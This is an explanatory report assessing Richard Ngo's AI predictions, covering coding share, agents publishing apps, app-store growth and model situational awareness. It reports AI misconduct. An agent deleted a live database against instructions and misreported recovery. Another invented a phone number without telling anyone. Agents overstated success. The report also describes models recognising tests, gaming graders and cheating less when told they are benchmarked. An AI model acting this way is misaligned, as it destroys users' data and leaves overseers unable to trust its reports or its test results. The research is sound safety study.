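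Whether AI has slightly less or slightly more than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research matters because the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic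 had probably crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts the same month.

METR's assessment found that AI could not yet do major work on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Most of the acceleration seems to come from people doing more with AI's help. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

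### Dario Amodei's prediction about 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much-quoted prediction. jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, gives it as "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." The six months ended in September 2025. Amodei added that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months, although programmers would still have to decide what a program should do.

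The prediction was unclear about whose code it covered and how to measure the share. Counting every generated line would be almost meaningless, because a short script can print millions of useless lines. Counting only merged code, meaning changes a team has accepted into its program, excludes most of the waste but still gives a line of routine setup the same weight as a line that solves a hard problem. Measuring the share by value would be more informative, but there is no agreed way to do it.

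jessicata judged the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines was not a relevant metric, and expected that AI wrote less than 90% of the merged code at large technology companies in September 2025. A commenter replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code. After looking at the transcript, though, the commenter thought that Amodei, who was discussing jobs, probably meant something like 90% of economically useful code. That is a harder standard, and the commenter also thought that the prediction had probably failed.

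They also disagreed about which companies to examine. In reply, jessicata cited an evaluation that treated Anthropic as the most favorable case and found the prediction false even there, measured by lines of code. The commenter doubted that Anthropic was the most favorable case, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that produce many similar, unoriginal programs. But Anthropic had stronger reasons than most companies to use its own product.

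Data from 2026 differ widely depending on whose code they cover. In February, METR estimated that Claude Code produced about 4% of commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. This figure leaves out other AI tools and code that developers copied from a chatbot, so AI's total share must have been higher. It also counts changes rather than lines. Still, it does not support the idea that AI was writing 90% of the world's code five months after the deadline.

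Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of this code, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. If engineers wrote no more code by hand than in 2024, their own code was at most one eighth of the total, and AI wrote at least 87.5%. They probably wrote less by hand, so AI's share of lines may well have passed 90%.

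The prediction was therefore wrong for the software industry as a whole in September 2025, and probably wrong for Anthropic too. By mid-2026 it had probably come true at Anthropic when measured by merged lines of code, at most about nine months late. There is no comparable evidence that AI accounts for 90% of the value.

Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and METR's estimate for the company's models is a doubling. Some of the extra code may be longer than necessary, and some may belong to experiments that engineers would once have considered too much trouble. A high share of AI-written code also does not mean that the AI worked autonomously. Even if an agent wrote every line of an app, the app would not satisfy Ngo's prediction if an engineer had to direct and correct the work throughout.

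## Releasing software to users and keeping it running

Ngo also predicted that AI systems would "distribute" the apps they make. A website only needs a public address, but a phone app usually has to go through Apple's or Google's store, which requires a developer account, forms, a privacy policy and a review. If the app is for a business, someone also has to own it legally, take payments, help customers and fix whatever breaks. An AI system can't sign a contract, so a person or company has to hold the accounts.

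### An agent submits an app to Apple

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could get an app published with almost no help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and asked it to publish a simple app in the App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

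| Step | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the developer account | People | Apple's policy requires a person |
| Write and build the app | Agent | The app works, but its sound switch does nothing |
| Sign the app with Apple's security certificates | Agent | No problems |
| Write the store listing and make screenshots | Agent | A screenshot had visible formatting errors |
| Put a privacy policy online | Agent | No problems |
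| Fill in Apple's forms | Agent | It invented a phone number |
| Approve two-factor logins | People | Apple blocks simulated clicks on these dialogs |
| Watch for Apple's decision | Agent | It lost track of its login details once, and its scaffold crashed once |
| Release the approved app | People | Apple's policy requires a person |

People stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent only for losing the login details. They are more worried that when a form required a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction and told nobody, even though it had asked for help with the login details. They found the fake number only when they read the logs. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make something up.

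Building and submitting the app cost $25. Checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975, because the agent looked every few minutes for ten days. Partway through, without being told to, it handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The steps that Apple reserves for people take little time, so they would hardly burden someone publishing one app, though they are more of an obstacle to a spammer publishing thousands. Setting up the agent took eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would have to do that only once. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published their results.

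This was a single run with a very simple app. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how an agent responds to a rejection. Rejections are common: Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The experiment also left out payments, customer support and repairs. Opus 4.6 came out shortly after Ngo's deadline, so its success doesn't show what an agent could have done in December 2025.

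### The argument from missing apps

In *Where's the Shovelware?* (September 2025), Mike Judge, a programmer with 25 years of experience, argued against the claims made for AI coding tools. If AI makes software so easy to build, there should be a lot more of it, including shovelware, which is cheap software turned out in bulk. Judge charted new releases, found no flood of phone apps, websites or games, and asked why there weren't "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main store for PC games.

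Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which made Judge doubt his own impressions. He then spent six weeks tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task. The median task took 21% longer with AI, according to a summary of *Where's the shovelware?*, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judge calculated that reaching significance would take another four months. His argument therefore depends more on the release charts than on this experiment.

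Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, made a similar argument in December 2025 under the name "The Gorman Paradox". The name refers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens if the universe should be full of them.

Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. This objection has held up well. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that there were 60% more new iPhone and iPad apps in December 2025 than a year before, so the increase had begun by the time Gorman asked where the apps were. Santo (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, recalls finding Judge's question compelling in September, when there was no visible surge in new software.

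The argument also depends on two assumptions that may be false. Conffab's *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) identifies the first, that people want more software and so will make more when it gets cheaper. The second is that new software appears where someone counts it. A hairdresser's booking site or a tool that an office builds for itself would never appear in an app store.

### New apps and code since 2025

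The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how many new apps appear in Apple's store. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports its figures, as does *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star.

| Period | New apps in Apple's App Store | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak) | 890,000 | |
| 2022 (the low) | 420,000 | |
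| 2025 | 600,000 | up 30% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 | up 84% |
| First half of 2026 | 560,000 | about double |

Appfigures, another research firm, found much the same. According to Digital Today, it estimated a rise for Apple's store of 80% in the first quarter of 2026 and 89% in April, both from a year earlier. If the first half's pace continues, 2026 will easily pass the 2016 record.

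MacStories' *App Store Chaos* says that Sensor Tower works from incomplete data and that Sensor Tower's trends are more reliable than its exact numbers. Apple's figures support that caution. Apple counted an average of 930 million downloads a week in 2025, or about 48 billion for the year, while Sensor Tower estimated 35.4 billion. The two may define a download differently.

AI is very probably the main cause of the rise. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools, and the timing fits. But the number of new apps is a poor measure of what AI can do, because it also depends on whether people expect to earn money from apps. It more than halved between 2016 and 2022, although programmers had not become worse at making them.

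Other stores have changed less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that new apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000 by 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that increase began before coding agents were common. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

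Sources disagree about whether game releases on Steam have accelerated. A post on a game developers' forum, *Is building games faster really better?*, points to a sharp rise in 2024 and 2025, mostly among what Steam's owner, Valve, calls "limited games", a label it applies until a game has attracted enough players. Naavik's *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here* finds only a continuation of the steady growth of earlier years, and suggests that games are harder to automate because they combine art, sound and design with code.

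On GitHub, both new projects and accepted code changes have risen well above their earlier trends since early 2025. Judge's argument was reasonable when he made it, but its premise is no longer true. A weaker version still holds, because even a doubling of new apps is far less than one would expect if every developer had become ten times as productive.

### Why more code leads to few extra releases

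Demirer and colleagues also followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types. The last column adds agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

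| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula below | All tools combined, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 (starting value) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

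Developers with all the tools wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more versions of their software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as reviewing. Suppose AI multiplies what a stage receives by A, and people put in the same effort as before. The stage's output then grows by the factor

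(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage's output depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. With those values, ρ is −3 and the factor becomes

(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

However large A gets, this never exceeds 1.59, so an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59%. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code up to releases, gives an increase of less than 10%. More code barely helps once people are reviewing and finishing as much as they can.

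The model is deliberately simple, and it underestimates how much agents increase releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model implies, probably because they also do some of the work after coding. As agents take over more of the later stages, the gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases should shrink.

These developers chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But when Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI, they found much smaller effects. Counting releases may also miss part of the benefit, because a release can contain more new features than it used to.

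### Few of the new apps find users

Downloads have not kept up with the number of apps. Sensor Tower estimates that downloads from Apple's store grew by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total was roughly flat for Apple and Google. It fell for Chrome extensions, where it had already been falling before agents arrived.

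More new apps now go almost unnoticed. During 2025, the share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, so the share with at least ten fell from about 21% to 14%. If there were 60% more new apps by December, the number that reached ten ratings grew by only about 7%.

This could mean that the new apps are worse, or that users have no time for more apps and no good way to find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), a Chinese article on data from the investment firm a16z, suggests another reason. Revenue from productivity apps in the US has roughly doubled, but general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude account for the growth and are taking business from specialized tools. People may not want a separate app for a task a chatbot can do, such as fixing their grammar.

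The Star describes a fairly successful case. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent five weeks building a news reader with AI and two more preparing it for the App Store. It got 1,300 downloads and earned about $500. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and got 20,000 downloads. That is far below the 100,000 users in the Manifold question on Ngo's prediction, and Pérez worked on both apps throughout. App store figures don't distinguish such apps from those that an agent built and submitted by itself, so they can't measure autonomy.

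Most of the new apps are too young for anyone to know how long they will last. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) examined 178,637 apps that had appeared in Apple's top charts since October 2026 and found that 20.3% had gone at least a year without an update. The sample covers only apps popular enough to chart, and most of the abandoned ones must predate the current wave. Apple may eventually remove abandoned apps. It took down about 72,000 apps in 2025 as part of a continuing cleanup of outdated ones.

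### Failures after release

In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from the showcase of Lovable, a rival app builder. In 170 of them, about one in ten, anyone could read users' information, such as names and email addresses. The apps' owners had no obvious way to notice, because an app whose database is missing access rules looks normal to someone using it.

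App store review provides some protection. Apple rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations in 2025, a total that includes apps people wrote by hand. But its reviewers approved the breathing app with a switch that didn't work and a fictional phone number. Websites like those on Lovable don't go through this kind of review.

Replit's agent caused the best-known accident. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was several days into building an app with it when the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began automatically separating test data from live data.

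Human programmers also delete databases by accident, which is why software teams usually restrict who can access live data. Lemkin's agent had only a plain-language instruction instead of such a restriction, and it did not follow the instruction. A customer who can't program would probably not know that a stronger safeguard was missing. These two cases date from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer such mistakes, but an error made once in a thousand actions matters much more when an agent has access to a running business for months.

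### Agents that run a shop

Several experiments have tested whether agents can keep an operation going for weeks or longer. These experiments require some of the skills needed to maintain an app, such as keeping records, handling customers and recovering from mistakes, though none of them involves maintaining one.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and money. Claude chose the products, ordered them from suppliers and set the prices, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money in the first phase, in the spring of 2025. Claude sold goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts and asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

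The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that the shop was now making a weekly profit and that the earlier failures had been fixed. But customers could still manipulate the agent into giving away inventory. In a version of the shop at the Wall Street Journal, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish and went broke. Andon Labs has since taken a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and asked an AI to make it profitable.

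Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over many simulated months. Each decision is easy, so the simulation mainly tests whether the agent can keep performing well over time. In the original 2025 paper, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson found that the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might forget an order, or assume that goods had arrived when they had not. Some then went into long stretches of irrelevant behaviour and rarely recovered. A model with a good average score can therefore still have an occasional failure that would ruin a real business.

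AI Village gives a group of agents open-ended goals and lets them work together on the internet for months. It costs about $50,000 a year. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agents have built word games and launched a newsletter, and the models of late 2025 were noticeably better at keeping a project going for several weeks. But agents often made things up or got stuck in loops, and trouble clicking through websites kept them from finishing basic tasks. They once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

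There was real progress at the shop and the village during 2025, mostly in avoiding known mistakes, but customers who want free stock will keep finding new ways to ask for it. Released software also keeps facing new problems, because its users, its attackers and the services it depends on keep changing.

Agents therefore look weaker at upkeep than at building or releasing software. An agent has taken a simple app through almost every step of publication, and people stayed involved more because of Apple's rules than because of the agent's limits. Finding users is harder, but most human developers fail at that too. There is no comparable case of an agent maintaining a released app for months with real customers and no one checking its work. The closest experiments ended in losses or needed human supervision, though nearly all used models that are now at least a year old.

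## Whether models understand their own situation

An agent that releases software unsupervised has to know whether its customers are real, which steps only a person can take, and how likely its own code is to fail. Ngo's first prediction was that neural networks would have "human-level situational awareness" by the end of 2025. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* briefly explains this as knowing that they are neural networks and understanding how their actions affect the world, and refers readers to a longer definition.

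### What the prediction requires

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define situational awareness as a model's ability to work out which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its current setting, and to use that knowledge when choosing what to do. A highly situationally aware model would know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, roughly how people trained it, what connects it to the outside world and how people will react to its behavior. They treat situational awareness as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behavior, and distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

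The definition covers at least four abilities:

- knowing facts about oneself, such as being a language model;
- recognizing present circumstances, such as whether a conversation is a test;
- predicting one's own behavior, such as whether one will finish a task;
- acting on this knowledge.

A model can know facts about itself and still fail to use them. A chatbot may correctly describe itself as a language model, for example, and then offer to phone a customer back tomorrow. Ngo and colleagues care most about models that use such knowledge reliably without being reminded.

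"Human-level" is hard to define here, because people don't need most of this knowledge, such as what text a model was trained on or how many copies of it are running. Researchers can ask people the same questions about an AI model, but some then test expertise in AI instead of self-knowledge. A fairer standard is how well people know their own situation. An ordinary adult nearly always knows that they are human and whether they are taking an exam, but is much less reliable at estimating how long a job will take.

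### From quiz questions to actions

In the first tests, in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues quizzed models about their design and training. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), they concluded that the models lacked at least some basic facts about themselves. Ngo and colleagues later put the questions to the first version of GPT-4, which got 85% right. Models therefore already had much of the factual knowledge when Ngo made the prediction.

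In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues built a broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), it covers seven components of situational awareness. Some questions ask for facts about the model or its relation to other entities, and others ask the model to predict how it would behave. In one category, the model reads a short text and decides whether it comes from a test or from real use. Later researchers have made that category a separate field of study, using much longer and more realistic material.

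Google DeepMind's tests are closer to Ngo's definition because the agent has to act on what it knows. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues introduced eleven challenges in which an agent has to reason about itself as a program running in a particular setting. In "Max Tokens", a settings file limits the agent to very short outputs, but the task requires a long one. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit, realizes the limit applies to itself, and edits the file.

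Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published a month before Ngo's deadline, reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the company's best model at the time, solved 3 of the 11 challenges, with scores broadly similar to those of earlier Gemini models. Three months later, the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model had a success rate of almost 100% on Max Tokens and two other challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The new model's performance on the rest was still uneven, and it stayed below the level at which Google DeepMind would raise an alert.

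A model that scores low on these challenges may still understand something about its situation. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes noted in its written reasoning that it was a language model in an artificial environment. When one challenge gave it a faulty calculator, it reasoned that strange tools in such environments may be there on purpose, because whatever checks the answers might depend on them, and it considered using the calculator's wrong results. That is a sensible guess about a test, but a shop owner whose checkout adds up prices incorrectly would want the agent to fix it.

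### Telling a test from real use

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They have studied it more than any other part of situational awareness, because a safety test is of little use if the model behaves well only when it knows someone is checking.

Researchers usually use the AUROC to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. It is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as looking more like a test than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tried nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

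Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models, 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as who would benefit most from the conversation. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best:

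| Company | AUROC of its weakest model tested | AUROC of its newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Some of this ability may come from recognizing a writing style. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which AI model took part. Every model they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Asking a model directly whether something is a test also gives it a hint, so the results probably show the most it can detect, not what it would notice without being asked.

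Even an AUROC of 0.89 for telling tests from real conversations is too low for an agent to rely on in ordinary work. At that level, a model could correctly flag about 80% of tests while wrongly flagging about 20% of real conversations. If 1% of conversations are tests, it would flag about 8 tests and 198 real conversations in every thousand, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates this prompted recognition from the unprompted kind, in which a model mentions during a task that it may be in a test. Unprompted recognition was common shortly before Ngo's deadline. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when Anthropic was testing it. According to Li and colleagues, the share of cases in which it said so rose from 20% to 80% during training. In the report released with Claude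 Haiku 4.5 that October, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic left out the full results for three extreme scenarios because the model had recognized them as tests so often that its behavior might not represent what it would do in reality.

### What developers report about current models

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but this distinction had only modest effects on the model's behavior.

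For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of the model's safety tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The 43% figure comes only from tests, so it can't show how often Mythos 5.2 would mistake a real job for a test.

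In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It shows that Fable 5.2 used information about its situation, but not that the model could have found that information itself. Using such information is, however, the part of the definition on which earlier models did worst.

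OpenAI reports a related behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that GPT-6 Astra did this in at least half the runs of one prominent safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now tells readers to weigh the absence of failures in its tests against the findings on evaluation awareness.

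A model can also notice that a setting is artificial but misunderstand its purpose. In *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini recognized that some environments were contrived but often took them for puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or for simulations without consequences, and sometimes behaved worse as a result. Several studies in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggest that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. One found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. A high recognition score is therefore weak evidence for the full skill in Ngo's definition.

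### Predicting which tasks will succeed

Someone who orders an app cares more about whether the agent can recognize its own mistakes than about whether it can tell it is being tested. Agents often report success when their work is broken, and researchers have measured how inaccurate the agents' confidence is.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from around the time of Ngo's deadline on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One agent wrote the code. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success either before the work began or after reading the finished code. This second agent could look through the project but not run anything. The AUROC here is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a task it completed than to one it failed.

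| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models were far too confident, and their estimates distinguished good work from bad little better than guessing would. Reading the finished code did not help and may have made the estimates worse, though the differences are too small to be sure. In one case, a model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that an agent could find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing plausible code, which then failed.

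Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks where the model went on to succeed.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate worked better than asking it for an ordinary review. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a list. The bug hunter gave it 25% after finding that a later step would drop the field, and the fix did fail. With Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs seemed to lower the estimates more for bad code than for good code. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered all estimates about equally, so it did little to distinguish good code from bad.

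Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, show what overconfidence costs. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. A model that accepts a contract with probability p of success can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars

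A model should accept a contract only if p, its probability of success, is above one half. On these terms, GPT-5.2-Codex would expect to earn 46 cents per task in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, but would actually lose 30 cents. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad estimates caused the losses. Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was soon accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

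Newer results look somewhat better. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), models estimated their chances of completing agent tasks through a command line. All were overconfident, but the best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by only 13 to 15 percentage points. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was off by 38 to 41 points. The tasks differ from those that Kaddour and colleagues used, so the better results may not reflect progress.

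People are poor judges of their own performance. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, misjudged their own speed. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better. Nobody has run the comparison on long coding tasks, where it would be expensive. A good human programmer can also run the program to see whether it works, which Kaddour and colleagues did not let their reviewers do.

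### Reports about internal states

If a customer asks an agent why it changed something, the answer is useful only if it reflects what happened inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, first released in 2025, that tested whether models can report on their internal states at all.

Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a control text. The difference is a pattern of numbers that represents the idea of capitals. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It replied immediately, before the injection could have changed its earlier words, so it could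 not have inferred the injection from them.

This worked about 20% of the time for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best models in the study, and only when Lindsey chose the right strength and place in the network. False alarms were close to zero, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the idea of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own. The model was apparently consulting its earlier internal state, not just rereading the conversation.

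Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, that the setting is unnatural, and that models may invent the details they add to a correct report. Later researchers have reproduced the basic result in openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which light additional training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of ideas that were not in that training, without false alarms. The ability may be more common than models' default answers suggest, but it is still far from that of an agent that can reliably explain why it chose one database over another.

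### Whether correct answers are only learned phrases

Developers train models to answer questions about what they are, so a correct answer may reflect only that training. Lindsey notes that a model may call itself a "transformer-based language model" without having examined anything about itself. If engineers secretly gave it a different design, it would presumably give the same answer.

This is a strong objection to quizzes, including the questions on which GPT-4 scored 85%. It is much weaker against Google DeepMind's challenges, because a model cannot lift a limit in a settings file by repeating a phrase. It also doesn't explain the injection experiments, since the model cannot have memorized which idea a researcher would pick. Some researchers have investigated another explanation, that the injection makes the conversation seem odd to the model, which then infers that something is wrong.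 *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same, changed only the hidden activity, and concluded that models do process information about their own internal state before they answer. This claim is only about how the models function.

A model may recognize a test through shortcuts, such as having seen the questions in its training data or detecting that the prompt is neater than what real people usually write. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 37 open models and found that the signals of recognition persisted when the prompts were rewritten. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models depend less on a prompt's layout and more on its context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished tests from real use by reading the internal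 activity of each of the six models it examined. This result is the weakest of the three, because information can be present in a network without affecting anything the model does.

People also learn from others that they have a brain, and nobody takes this to mean that they don't understand that fact. Under Ngo's definition, the test is whether a model can use what it knows, so where the knowledge came from matters less than whether the model applies it in situations its training did not cover.

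### Verdict on the prediction

In December 2025, the prediction was true in the narrow sense given by its short explanation, but probably false under its full definition. Leading models could identify themselves as neural networks, describe how they worked, and often recognize when they were being tested. But Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the challenges that required it to act on knowledge of its own setup, and coding agents predicted success rates two to three and a half times their actual rates. The best model in Needham and colleagues' study was also worse than people at recognizing tests, though stronger models came out later that year.

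The case for the prediction is stronger in December 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered three of the hardest challenges within two months of the deadline, and Fable 5.2 seems to change its behavior when it learns what a task is for. Current models can clearly state more facts about themselves than most people could about their own brains. The prediction is now more likely true than false if the four abilities are averaged, and it was about a year late at most. If it requires human-level skill in each ability, it remains unproven, mainly because there is no good evidence that the newest agents know when their own work will fail.

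## How Richard Ngo's list fared at its deadline

Ngo gave the app prediction a better than even chance. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market site, were more doubtful. The price in their market, *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, implied a probability of roughly 36% in December 2024 and 29% by early November 2025.

Only two traders joined in those eleven months, bringing the total to 31, and the amount bet grew by about 250 units of play money. The seven-point fall reflects a handful of opinions, so it is weak evidence about AI.

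The rules required that an AI write at least 99% of the code and that the app reach some scale, such as 100,000 users. They excluded a to-do list that one person bought for $10,000 but everyone else thought was garbage, and a garbage app that went viral only because an AI had made it.

The commenter who proposed the scale condition reasoned that no apps would get that big if AI could make only toy apps, but many would if it could make serious ones. The second claim now looks doubtful, because agents make far better apps than in 2025 but most new apps still get hardly any users.

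There seems to be no public record of how the question resolved. The answer was more likely no, but a yes was possible because the rules let people ask for any number of changes in plain language. A skilled developer could satisfy the 99% rule by typing hundreds of requests, though few people would call the resulting app autonomous.

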